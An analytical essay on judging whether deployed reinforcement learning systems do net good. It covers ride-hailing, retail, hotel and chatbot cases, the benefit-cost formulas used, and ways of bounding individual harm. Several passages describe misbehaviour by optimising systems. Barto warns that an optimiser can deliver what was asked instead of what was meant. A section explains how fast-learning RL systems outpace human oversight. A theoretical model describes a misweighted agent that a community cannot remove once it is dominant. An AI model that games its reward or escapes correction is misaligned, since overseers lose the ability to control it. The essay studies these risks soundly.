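# Making Sure Reinforcement Learning Applications Do More Good Than Harm

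## Reinforcement learning in use and the question of net benefit

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine that would try actions at random, cancel those followed by a pain signal and make permanent those followed by a pleasure signal. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began building the modern field in the late 1970s, and in 2025 they received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. RL now helps to choose videos, bid for adverts, dispatch taxis and train chatbots.

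Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed forty years of this research and closed with the problems still ahead. These included making the methods stronger and easier to apply, and ensuring that applications "make positive contributions to our lives that outweigh any negative consequences". The second requires weighing the effects of a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down in advance, so it helps to know how such a system learns its behaviour.

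### The learning loop

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, use a video app as their running example. A user opens the app and a video starts. The user swipes it away or watches to the end, and another one starts. Each time, the RL system goes round the same loop:

1. It reads the situation, which here means the videos this user has watched and skipped.
2. It takes an action: it picks the next video.
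3. It receives a reward, a single number, such as the minutes the user then watches.
4. It updates its rule for picking, so that choices that earned more become likelier in similar situations.

The rule an RL system uses to choose its actions is called its *policy*. A system that recommends videos, for example, is not told which video would have been the right one. Barto contrasts this with supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, where each training example includes a correct answer and the system learns from its error. A reward only evaluates the choice the system made, so whoever gives the reward need not know what a better choice would have been. Designers can therefore use RL on problems they could not solve themselves, but for the same reason they may not foresee the solution.

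The system tries to increase the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time. Designers usually weight near rewards more heavily than distant ones with a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Small differences in the discount factor γ have a large effect on how much later rewards count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the values used in several commercial systems. The shopping site Taobao used 0.5 per day when it ranked new products, so a sale three days ahead counted for an eighth of a sale now. Meta used 0.9998 per minute for advertising bids, so a reward keeps about 75% of its value if it is one day ahead and about 13% if it is one week ahead. At either setting, an effect that takes a month to appear has almost no weight, even if the reward measures it.

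Learning also requires exploration. To find out whether a user likes cookery videos, the app has to show them some, so it is partly experimenting on its users.

A *bandit* is a simpler RL method that learns which action earns the most reward in the current situation, without planning for how its actions affect later situations. The name comes from a gambler who must find out which slot machine arm pays best. Bandits are common in targeted advertising. A bandit that recommends videos can learn that a user finishes cookery clips, but it cannot plan a sequence of clips that makes it harder for the user to stop watching next month. Gilbert and colleagues count this limit as a protection against manipulation. However, a bandit will still try to maximize a badly chosen reward.

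### Systems that stop learning and systems that go on

Some developers freeze the policy before release. Meta's bidding system learned from about 200,000 logged campaigns, and the company then shipped only a couple of dozen tuned numbers for its existing bidding formula. A reviewer can test a policy like this and know that it will not change afterward. But a frozen policy cannot adapt, as Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) point out in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot arm that learned to place one type of object will probably fail when the factory changes the object.

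Other systems keep learning after deployment. Every ten seconds, the ride-hailing company DiDi updates its estimates of what a driver's location is worth. Facebook retrains its notification policy once a day on data the policy generated. Approving such a system means approving a way of learning, because the policy it will use next month does not exist yet.

Chatbots don't fit neatly into either group. To train InstructGPT, whose training recipe went into the first ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers. It then trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer, and used RL to adjust the language model to score well. Each round consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, which makes it a bandit problem. The RL stopped after release, and users interacted with an ordinary model producing text. Developers have since added RL on problems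 with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to train models that reason at length. In all these cases, a bad reward can damage the model during training, and the effects can show up later in millions of conversations, even though the chatbot doesn't learn during them.

That last point no longer holds everywhere. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns them into rewards and releases a new version of its model about every five hours. For its code-completion feature, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next training step.

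### Where RL is in use

Rawat looked for documented field applications of RL outside robotics and game-playing. He concluded that these "are rare, and few have adequate documentation". The table lists the main cases he accepts, with what the RL part decides and what surrounds it.

| Area | Operator or system | What the RL part decides | What surrounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | YouTube | Which videos enter a pool of candidates | A separate model scores the pool and builds the page |
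| Notifications | Facebook | Whether to send or drop a message | A controller keeps the sending rate near its old level |
| Advertising | Meta | The settings of a bidding formula | The formula places the bids |
| Ride-hailing | DiDi | The future value of having a driver in a given place | A matching algorithm assigns drivers to passengers |
| Hotels | China Lodging Group | The average discount | A standard optimiser divides rooms among sales channels |
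| Retail prices | Tmall | The price itself | Little, though training starts from past prices |
| Stock control | Tmall | The target stock for each product | A classical rule turns the target into an order |
| Video compression | YouTube | How coarsely to compress each frame | The existing encoder |
| Building cooling | Two commercial sites | Temperature and equipment settings | Existing controllers, which take over if no action looks safe |
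| Chip design | Google | Where components sit on the chip | Ordinary design and manufacturing checks |
| Chatbots | OpenAI | The model's parameters, before release | No RL while the model serves users |

Most of these operators kept a conventional optimiser or controller and used RL for one narrow task within it. DiDi's matching algorithm is standard in operations research, and the company uses RL only to estimate whether a driver sent to one district will be worth more an hour from now than a driver sent to another. Tmall, Alibaba's retail platform, gave RL the most control, with one system that set prices directly and another that runs replenishment for more than 100,000 products.

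Rawat found RL in finance only in tests on historical data, and found none in healthcare. He attributes these gaps to the difficulty of experimenting on live decisions in those fields and to the lack of fast, plentiful feedback. But his count also depends on what companies publish. Five years earlier, Whittlestone and colleagues listed J.P. Morgan's electronic trading and Google's data-centre cooling as practical uses of RL. Rawat won't count Google's cooling system until a public primary source shows that an RL controller runs it. There are probably more deployments than have been documented, and failures are probably the least documented, since most of the accounts come from the operators' own engineers.

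### Harms that come from rankers

Many of the harms that people blame on RL in public debate come from *rankers*, which are not RL in the strict sense. Rankers are supervised models that predict what a user will click or watch, and companies repeatedly retrain them on what users did.

Gilbert and colleagues list familiar harms, including disturbing children's videos and radicalisation on YouTube, and Facebook's part in ethnic violence in Myanmar, but note that these sites largely rely on static machine learning, with some movement at Google towards RL. Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate the dangers of a badly designed RL reward with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that algorithms built to maximise clicks have changed users' preferences, making people more predictable and more extreme. Russell is discussing content selection in general, most of which did not use RL, and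 Whittlestone and colleagues present his claim as a suggestion and report no measurement of the effect. They also cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that reproduced thousands of offensive tweets, but concede in a footnote that the type of algorithm behind it is unknown.

The confusion is understandable because a retrained ranker also runs in a loop. The model predicts clicks, the site shows whatever scores highest, users click on some of it, and those clicks train the next model. Suppose a celebrity's face in a thumbnail predicts clicks. Once the ranker favours such thumbnails, makers of poor videos add celebrity faces, and the prediction becomes less accurate. Engineers chose the metric and decided when to retrain, and no part of the software planned what followed. Gilbert and colleagues call this arrangement "human-driven RL".

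The record of social media is good evidence of what happens when a company optimises engagement in a feedback loop with its users. It is much weaker evidence of what an algorithm does when it plans several steps ahead. A reviewer who blames RL for harm caused by a ranker may recommend the wrong fix, such as replacing the learning algorithm when the problem is the choice of clicks as the goal.

### Barto's argument from engineering

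Barto warns that any method that optimises can deliver what its designer asked for instead of what the designer meant. He cites King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who retold the horror story "The Monkey's Paw" in 1964 to warn about this problem. Such errors do little harm in simulation. In the 1990s Barto's student Robert Crites trained elevator controllers on 60,000 simulated hours each, so their mistakes during training affected only simulated passengers. In simulation, the controllers beat the best conventional methods the group knew of, but nobody installed one in a building. The risk is greater when a system learns among people, or when developers move a policy from simulation into the real world.

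Barto finds reassurance in history. Engineers and architects have optimised their designs for hundreds of years, mostly to everyone's benefit, and have developed ways to manage the risks. Control engineers have dealt from the start with automatic controllers whose misbehaviour could be catastrophic. Barto therefore thinks RL developers have an obligation to adapt and extend those practices.

This works best where RL does a control engineer's job. A cooling plant has temperature limits that someone can write down and an older controller that can take over, whereas a video feed has no physical model or agreed limit. Gilbert and colleagues observe that control engineers have succeeded with chemical plants and heating but would struggle to design a music recommendation policy by hand. Barto does not discuss a second gap in the analogy, which is that the owner and viewers of a video app may not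 agree on what failure is, as the owner and users of a bridge do.

When he received the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto applied the same standard to AI companies. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* quotes him telling the Financial Times that "releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice." He compared the practice to testing a bridge by having people use it. TechSpot reports that he also objected to the companies' motive, which he said was the prospect of charging for access to huge data centres. In these reports Barto does not say which safeguards are missing or what harm has followed, so his remark is better read as a standard for companies than as evidence that a particular release did harm. He said "I don't have a prescription for it" when Brodsky asked him, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher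 contemplates AI's future*, how to make AI systems act by human values.

Cursor's five-hour cycle shows how far reinforcement learning practice has moved away from simulators. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because simulating users always introduces some modelling error. This reason is technically sound, but relying on real users also means that they supply the trials and are affected by the system's mistakes.

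### Why RL strains human oversight

One traditional safeguard is a person who can step in. The European Commission's expert group on AI asked for human oversight in its 2019 guidelines, but Whittlestone and colleagues explain why RL makes this hard to provide. Oversight is fairly simple when software advises a doctor or a lawyer on an identifiable decision. An RL system may instead run a whole process through many tiny decisions. Their example is a system that adjusts a building's energy use so often that nobody could review the adjustments even afterwards, and that is too opaque for anyone to catch a mistake as it happens. If the system also goes on learning, its behaviour may change faster than its overseers can follow. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make a mistake before it can learn from experience to avoid it.

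"Making Sure Reinforcement Learning Applications Do More Good Than Harm" identifies three things people can still do: review decisions afterwards, watch the running system and intervene, and build in limits beforehand, such as a threshold at which the system shuts down and alerts someone. The paper expresses doubt that these are always enough, and predicts that commercial pressure will push towards less human checking because it is slow.

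Much of this was a forecast in 2021. Rawat's cases suggest that operators have so far avoided the worst predicted harms by limiting what RL controls. Nobody can inspect each of the tens of millions of matches DiDi makes a day, but its engineers can read the formula that turns RL's estimates into matches, and the cooling system hands control back when it finds no safe action. The forecast seems more likely to hold for systems that retrain on user data every few hours.

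### Three kinds of feedback

An analyst can test a model that makes a one-off prediction of how long a user will watch a video by computing its average error on recordings it has never seen. The test is fair because the prediction did not affect how long the user watched. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback in RL systems, each of which undermines this test in a different way and can be explained using a thermostat.

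*Control feedback* occurs when a policy responds to a situation it has helped create. The thermostat switches the furnace on and then responds to the temperature the furnace has changed, but its rule stays the same. In the video app, today's choice becomes part of the viewing history that tomorrow's choice depends on. A new policy will lead users into situations that were rare under the old one, so the old recordings contain little data about them.

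*Behavioural feedback* occurs when the policy changes in response to the rewards it has earned. A smart thermostat, for example, adjusts how quickly it fires the furnace based on how steady the room's temperature stayed. The assessor must then evaluate a policy that keeps changing and that also affects what evidence is available, because an app that never shows a topic collects no evidence about who would have liked it. Responsibility also becomes less clear. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible for what a person sees next if that person watches violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer more of them.

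*Exogenous feedback* occurs when a system changes the wider world in ways that then alter the conditions it works in. If enough homes have smart thermostats, the devices may change what temperatures people find comfortable, and therefore how much electricity a region uses. Creators may learn from a video recommender's choices that outrage attracts more views. These changes also affect people who never used the product, and may not appear in the operator's logs.

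A kind of feedback can persist in the world even when designers leave it out of their algorithm. A bandit ignores control feedback, but users still grow bored or hooked, which designers see as unexplained drift. A policy trained once on old records has no behavioural feedback and fewer chances to exploit a flawed reward, but it becomes outdated as conditions change. Retrained rankers have these problems too, but RL differs by making the effect of actions on later situations part of what the system optimises. Gilbert and colleagues classify the problem using mostly hypothetical examples, and they do not measure the size of exogenous feedback in any deployed system. Their practical proposal is the Reward Report, a document that developers keep up to date over a system's life.

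### The operator's gain and the net social effect

The results that companies report for RL are mostly business results. Rawat's list includes viewing time at YouTube, sales value at Taobao, revenue per room in hotels, and capital tied up in Tmall's stock. Improvements measured against live controls are usually between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, which is worth a great deal at that scale. Even when these numbers are sound, they don't answer Barto's question, because they measure what the operator gained.

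To answer it, one needs the *comparison policy*, meaning what would be done without the new system, and then the gains and losses of everyone affected relative to it. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the comparison policy and Uᵢ for how well things go for person or group i. The *net social effect* is

Σᵢ wᵢ [Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(π₀)]

where the weights wᵢ state how much each party's gain or loss counts. The operator is one of the parties in that sum.

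The operator's gain is sometimes a fair guide to the total benefit. A building that uses less energy for cooling saves its owner money and reduces pollution for everyone else, provided the rooms stay comfortable. Hotel revenue is a less clear guide. In the Chinese chain's pilot, one hotel earned more mainly by filling more rooms and another mainly by charging higher rates. Filling a room that would have stood empty can benefit both guest and hotel, but charging more for a room that would have sold anyway just moves money from the guest to the hotel. Longer viewing time could mean that users are better or worse off, since, as Whittlestone and colleagues note, engagement can grow because people find more that they enjoy or because they see more that provokes them. They doubt that a reward function alone can both maximise a company's long-term profit and guarantee that users aren't harmed, and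 they expect profit to drive most commercial deployments.

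## Counting benefits and harms

A total of gains and losses depends on choices the assessor makes first: what to compare the new policy with, whose outcomes to include, which outcomes to record, how long to follow them, and how much weight to give each person. Extended over time, the formula for the net social effect becomes

Σₜ Σᵢ dₜ wᵢ [uᵢₜ(π) − uᵢₜ(π₀)]

Here uᵢₜ is how well things go for person i in year t, and dₜ is the weight on that year. The other symbols mean what they did before. Nobody knows the outcomes in advance, so in practice each u is an expected value.

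Officials already make these choices when they assess public spending and regulation. In the UK, they follow the government's *Green Book* (2026), a manual for estimating the costs, benefits and risks of different options. A company releasing an app doesn't have to use it, but the manual's steps fit the problem well.

### What to compare with, whom to include, what to record

Under the Green Book, officials must keep "business as usual" on the final shortlist as the benchmark for every other option. Business as usual is a forecast of what would happen if current arrangements continued. If drivers' pay was going to rise anyway, that rise does not count as a benefit of a new dispatch system.

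A new system can look beneficial or harmful depending on what it is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes initial simulations of DiDi's RL dispatcher, using three days of data from each of three cities. In one city, the new dispatcher raised driver income by 1.36% over a dispatcher that only minimised pickup distances, while a version of DiDi's previous RL dispatcher raised it by 1.96%. Switching from the distance-based dispatcher to the new one would therefore raise driver income there, but switching from the older RL dispatcher would lower it by about 0.6%.

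The next choice is whose benefits and harms to count. The Green Book covers effects on UK residents, and officials have to look beyond their own organisation to other public bodies, businesses, households and charities. An operator's records usually cover only its customers and workers. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example where counting only the people served is too narrow. When a hospital system gives one patient an appointment, another may wait longer, so the value of the policy has to include its effects on the patients still waiting as well as on the one who gets the appointment.

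Officials put a money value on outcomes where they can and describe the rest alongside the total. They count costs and benefits over the whole life of a proposal, from development to shutdown. They also have to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, because appraisals have tended to be too optimistic. That correction seems worth copying for RL, where most published results come from the operators' own engineers.

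### Two kinds of discounting

The weight on year t is usually dₜ = 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the *social discount rate*. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets r at 3.5% a year after inflation for short-term proposals. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, explain where this number comes from:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

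The term δ reflects a plain preference for having things sooner. The term g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, so μg lowers the weight on future benefits when people are expected to be richer. The term L allows for catastrophes. Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the rate to 3%, partly because they think 2% growth is too optimistic.

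The discount factor γ used in training resembles a social discount rate but serves a different purpose. Tmall's pricing system used 0.99 per day, so a reward one year away kept 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, of its value. At the Treasury's rate, it would keep 96.6%. As a social discount rate, Tmall's setting would be roughly 3,800% a year.

Engineers choose the discount factor γ to get a policy that learns reliably and performs well, so nobody at Tmall has to believe that next year's shoppers matter 39 times less than today's. In the cases Rawat collected, Alibaba's stock-control team tuned the factor like any other training setting. The hotel system used no discounting, because each of its problems ended on the night of the guest's stay. DiDi's system adds up a driver's expected income only to the end of the working day, so a driver quitting next month does not affect its calculations at any value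 of γ.

An assessor therefore can't measure social benefit by the system's own return, even if the reward is well designed. The assessor needs a separate count of harms and benefits, in which an effect that arrives next month counts almost in full.

### Weights on people

If every wᵢ equals 1, a pound counts the same whoever receives it. The usual argument against this is that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A common formula is

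wᵢ = (average income ÷ person i's income)^ε

where ε measures aversion to inequality. According to Freeman and Groom, the Green Book uses 1.3. At that value, a pound for someone on half the average income counts as 2.46 pounds, and a pound for someone on twice the average counts as 0.41. They recommend 1.25 and consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. They also advise against using the discount rate to deal with fairness, which belongs in these weights or in the outcomes, where readers can see it.

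### Driver income at DiDi

After the simulations, DiDi tested its RL dispatcher in five cities for two weeks, alternating every three hours with its standard dispatcher, which did not look ahead. The table gives the changes that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report, with a simple average added. The completion rate is the share of requests that ended in a completed trip, and the answer rate is the share that a driver accepted.

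| City | Matching calls | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4,456,166 | +1.977% | +0.260% | +0.087% |
| II | 6,075,712 | +1.255% | +0.680% | +0.530% |
| IV | 1,036,612 | +0.279% | +0.453% | +0.455% |
| V | 469,739 | −0.739% | −0.822% | −0.867% |
| VI | 189,366 | +0.145% | −1.102% | −0.300% |
| Average weighted by calls | | +1.342% | +0.422% | +0.296% |
| Plain average of cities | | +0.583% | −0.106% | −0.019% |

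The headline income gain of 1.342% largely reflects Cities I and II, which supplied 86% of the calls. If each city counts equally, the income gain falls by more than half and the other two measures turn slightly negative. Both averages are correct, but the equally weighted one describes the typical city in the trial rather than the typical call, so it is more relevant to the mayor of a small city. The engineers suspect that looking ahead helps less where drivers and passengers are sparse. They give no margins of error for the city figures, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

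It is also unclear how much of the income gain benefits society. In this study, driver income is proportional to the value of completed trips, so when drivers earned more, passengers paid more. Economists who model ride-hailing leave such payments out of social welfare because one party gains exactly what the other loses. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) defines social welfare as the value riders get from their trips minus riders' and drivers' waiting costs, without counting fares. In *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (2024), a payment from the platform to waiting drivers also cancels out.

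By that standard, the completion rate is the most informative column, because a completed trip is worth something to the passenger. It rose much less than income did. If both dispatchers received about the same number of requests, the average completed trip brought in about 0.9% more under the RL system. Perhaps the system favoured longer or more expensive trips, and some people who wanted short rides may have been worse off.

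The trial report also contains no waiting times. In the simulations, the standard dispatcher minimised the total distance drivers travelled to their passengers, while the RL system treated pickup distance as one penalty among several terms. The engineers tuned the weight of that penalty to at most 0.004 for City I, compared with 0.22 to 0.55 for City II. City I had the largest rise in driver income, and part of that rise may have come from making passengers wait longer.

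Nor does it cover the following:

- the fares passengers paid for comparable trips
- traffic and fuel use
- the income of taxi drivers and drivers on rival platforms
- drivers' hours and costs
- how the extra income was spread among DiDi's drivers

DiDi later launched the system fully in one city and estimated a gain of about 5.3% by comparing that city with 36 others. The figure is an undisclosed mix of the performance measures, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain went to drivers or to passengers.

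Transfers matter even when they are left out of the total. In *Price Cycles*, drivers hold out together until fares rise. Total welfare and drivers' gains both fall, but riders as a group can gain because those who get a ride may pay less on average. A reader who saw only the total would miss this. Distributional weights make transfers affect the total. With ε at 1.3, moving one yuan from a passenger on the average income to a driver on half of it adds 1.46 to the weighted total. If the passenger is the poorer of the two, the same payment lowers the weighted total.

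### New value and transfers in hotel revenue

The gains in the hotel pilot can be roughly divided into new value and transfers. In *A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested China Lodging Group's RL system in five Shanghai hotels from March to June 2015. Rawat reports the results relative to a weighted mix of other hotels in the city. Revenue per available room rose by 11.80%, the average room rate by 5.93% and occupancy by 5.15%.

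Imagine a hotel with 100 rooms, 80 of them full at 200 yuan a night, which earns 16,000 yuan. After these changes, about 84.1 rooms are full at 211.86 yuan, and the hotel earns about 17,820. The extra 1,820 yuan has two parts:

- 80 rooms that would have sold anyway bring in 11.86 yuan more each, or about 950 yuan, which is a transfer from guests.
- 4.1 rooms that would have stood empty bring in 211.86 yuan each, or about 870 yuan.

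So about 52% of the extra revenue is a transfer. This share doesn't depend on the starting figures of 80 rooms and 200 yuan, but it varies between hotels. At a hotel serving business travellers, where the rate rose by 9.65% and occupancy by 3.44%, it was about 72%. At one with mixed demand, where the rate rose by 7.47% and occupancy by 10.37%, it was about 40%.

The other 870 yuan is an inexact measure of new value. Guests who took the extra rooms presumably valued them at more than they paid, which would make the benefit larger. But cleaning and heating the rooms costs money, and if the guests would otherwise have slept at a hotel across the street, much of the gain is that hotel's loss. The split between room rate and occupancy is also uncertain. The rise in revenue was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the separate rises in room rate (p = 0.116) and occupancy (p = 0.136) were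 not.

Comparing an RL system with a weak policy can make a transfer of money from customers to a business look like better management. Tmall let an RL system mark down 500 luxury products and compared them with 2,000 similar products priced by staff. Profit per visitor stayed positive under RL but turned negative under the staff, who had cut prices below cost to clear stock. The shop clearly did better under RL, but shoppers lost some chances to buy below cost.

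### Who loses when the average improves

Group averages can also conceal harm to individuals. Suppose that 50% of patients survive under an old treatment and 60% under a new one. It is tempting to conclude that the new treatment saved 10% of patients and harmed nobody. The same survival rates are also compatible with harm to 40% of them. For 100 patients, the extremes are:

| What would happen to the patient | Least harm | Most harm |
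|---|---|---|
| Survives under either treatment | 50 | 10 |
| Survives only under the new one | 10 | 50 |
| Survives only under the old one | 0 | 40 |
| Dies under either treatment | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 50 patients survive under the old treatment and 60 under the new. If p₀ and p₁ are the old and new survival rates, the share of patients that the new treatment harms lies between these limits:

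max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

More data of the same kind will not narrow this range, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody sees what would have happened to that patient under the other. As Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, this problem remains even when the comparison between the groups is unbiased.

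They narrow the range by assuming that patients who would survive under one treatment are at least as likely as other patients to survive under the second. This is often reasonable, because some people are healthier than others. In the example, the assumption lowers the maximum from 40% to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. It would be a bad assumption for two drugs that suit opposite kinds of patient.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses recorded characteristics instead. Suppose the new treatment raises survival from 20% to 60% among the young, who are half the patients, and lowers it from 80% to 60% among the old, who are the other half. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%. Applying the limits to each group shows that the new treatment harms between 10% and 30% of all patients. If doctors give it only to the young, overall survival rises to 70% and the share harmed falls to at most 10%.

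Kallus aims to flag product changes that may hurt many users even though the average outcome barely changes. An average effect of zero could mean that the change affected no one, or that large gains and losses cancelled out. Such cancellation is a serious possibility for an RL system that treats each user differently.

### Training a policy to avoid individual harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) builds this concern into the learning process. Its opening example has four invented patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points. Surgery for everyone at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching everyone to medication at the later point gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from one half to one quarter.

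Their method compares each action with a reference action, such as the mildest treatment. From past records, it estimates the harm rate HR, which is the share of people in a given situation for whom the action turns out worse than the reference. It then replaces each recorded outcome Y with

R = Y − β × HR

and runs an ordinary RL algorithm on the adjusted records. The number β sets how much average benefit to give up for less harm.

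Estimating the harm rate (HR) requires the same missing information as before. Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. In the version they use most, they also assume that outcomes follow a bell curve. Suppose the new action is better by 1 on average and outcomes under each action have a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5 and 13% if ρ is 0.9. No one can tell from the records which value of ρ is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range.

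Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, each with 1,000 individuals followed for 20 steps and 100 repetitions. Of the methods compared, it caused the least harm and had the second-best average outcome, after ordinary RL. They then applied it to HIV drug choices in a set of 8,916 synthetic patients with 60 monthly records each. Ordinary RL reached an outcome score of 6.063 with a harm rate of 26.8%. With ρ at 0.5, the new method cut the harm rate to between 12.6% and 6.5%, depending on β, and its score fell to between 5.317 and 4.901. This is a substantial loss of 12% to 19%, although Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable. Whether the reduction in harm justifies the loss depends on β, which is a moral choice.

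Their table gives ordinary RL the same harm rate, 26.8%, whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1, although their formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ. They appear to have varied ρ when training but held it fixed when scoring, so the table does not show how much the reported harm would change if the assumed value were wrong. Their definition of harm also compares outcomes only within the same month, so a drug that makes a patient feel worse now and much better later counts as harmful.

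### Rules for weighing gains against losses

Even if people knew exactly what everyone would gain and lose, they would disagree about which policy to choose. The invented example below compares three possible changes to a dispatch system by their effects on three groups of equal size. Starting incomes are in brackets. The weighted total uses ε = 1.3 and treats passengers' income as the average.

| Change | Passengers (100) | App drivers (60) | Taxi drivers (40) | Plain total | Weighted total |
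|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | −1 | +4 | +2.7 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +2.9 |
| C | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +5.6 |

**Simply adding up gains and losses** favours A, which creates the most money. This rule can justify almost any loss to a small group if enough other people gain a little.

Only B passes the rule that **no one may be made worse off**. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, and it is hard to object to one. But the rule also protects the existing distribution. It rules out C, in which the richest group gives up 1 so that the poorest can gain 2.

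**A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers.** All three changes pass because their gains exceed their losses. The test does not require the winners to pay. If passengers gave taxi drivers 1 out of their gain of 4, change A would leave passengers 3 ahead, app drivers 1 ahead and taxi drivers where they started, so everyone would do at least as well as under B. Without that payment, taxi drivers lose 1.

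One way to compare the options is to give priority to the worst off. Under the strict version, only the poorest group counts, and C ranks first, raising taxi drivers to 42. The weighted total is a milder version, and C ranks first under it too. The strict version would justify a huge loss to everyone else for a tiny gain to the poorest group.

**One rule is to exclude any policy that violates certain rights, whatever its total benefit.** The table is not enough to apply this rule. If A worked by tracking taxi drivers' phones without their consent, the rule would exclude it however much passengers gained. It is hard to agree on a list of rights short enough that some policy can satisfy all of them.

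Zhao applies a version of this last rule to medicine. Developers should rule out a forbidden treatment with a constraint that holds whatever the reward, not just with a large negative reward, because a system that maximises reward may accept the penalty in exchange for enough benefit elsewhere. Zhao also points out that equal treatment, equal benefit and equal health lead to different policies when resources are scarce, and recommends that researchers report several such measures and state which one they chose.

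The survival example shows that "no one worse off" is ambiguous. If nobody can tell in advance which patients the new treatment will harm, every patient has reason to prefer its 60% chance of survival to the old treatment's 50%, and in that sense no one is worse off. Afterwards, though, up to 40 in 100 patients may have died who would have lived under the old treatment. The first sense seems right for choosing between the treatments today. The second gives a reason to keep looking for what distinguishes the patients the new treatment harms, because once doctors can recognise them, ignorance no longer justifies giving them that treatment.

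### The dispute over a single total

Some people think that assessors should not combine everything into one number, partly because the total can improve while one of the harms gets worse. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models an AI agent that scores each action by a weighted sum of four harms (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and acts only if the score is no worse than that of doing nothing. Suppose deceit has a weight of 0.1 and greed a weight of 1. An action that reduces greed by 1 and increases deceit by 5 improves the score by 0.5. By the agent's weights, this is better than doing nothing, but the community may care far more about deceit. In the model, a policy with badly misaligned weights can leave the community worse off, and the community cannot get rid of the policy once it has become dominant. This result is theoretical and rests on strong assumptions, with no data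 from real systems, but any weighted score can improve while one harm gets worse.

Another objection is that the ranking may depend on weights that nobody can determine precisely. In the dispatch example, A beats B only when ε is below about 1.2, and Freeman and Groom's plausible range of 1 to 1.5 includes values on both sides of that threshold. Zhao makes a similar point about rewards that combine several health outcomes. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the researchers have not specified the problem properly and should not claim that one policy is best.

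The standard reply is that any choice between options implies weights, even if the company refuses to state them. A company that chooses A over B accepts a loss of 1 for taxi drivers in return for an extra 3 for passengers, so it acts as if a taxi driver's yuan is worth less than three times a passenger's. If the company states the weight, taxi drivers can at least dispute it.

This reply is strong against a company that releases a system and says the harms are too hard to compare with the benefits. It is weaker against someone who rejects A because it violates a right. That person would still reject A if passengers gained 300, so they aren't applying an exchange rate between benefits and harms. Someone who is unsure whether the correct weight is 2 or 4 can also reasonably decline to rank A and B until more is known, if the delay does no great harm.

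The UK government takes a middle course. Officials calculate a total, then consider it alongside the effects they could not value in money, the risks, the cost to the public sector and the distribution of gains and losses, rather than choosing projects on benefit-cost ratios alone. They also calculate *switching values*, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worthwhile. The ε of 1.2 in the dispatch example is the same kind of figure.

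Separate outcomes often show whether a system did better overall, without anyone having to decide how much each outcome matters. In DiDi's trial, all three measures rose in Cities I, II and IV, and all three fell in City V. On these measures, the new dispatcher was better in the first group and worse in City V under any positive weights. Only in City VI, where drivers earned 0.145% more and the completion rate fell by 1.102%, would the company have to decide how much a driver's income counts against a passenger's ride.

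## Setting the reward and its limits

To train an RL system, designers have to turn the account of benefits and harms into a reward that software can calculate repeatedly from the operator's records. The reward leaves out people who do not appear in those records and effects that arrive too late to trace to any particular action. It is usually a rule for combining *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designers want.

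### How Tmall prices an empty shelf

The textbook objective for stock control adds up a loss for each day:

b × (units customers wanted but could not buy) + h × (units left over)

Here b is the cost of one missed sale and h is the cost of keeping one unit for a day. According to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba does not use this formula for Tmall because nobody can see how many more customers would have bought a product after it sold out, and because b and h are hard to estimate. Alibaba instead scores its policies on the *stockout rate*, which is the percentage of days that end with the product sold out, and the *turnover time*, which is roughly the number of days a unit sits in the warehouse.

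A reward that combines the stockout rate and turnover time has to weigh one against the other. In the company's tests on past data, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counted as much as cutting turnover time by about two days. In live operation, the weights depend on the business's service and turnover targets.

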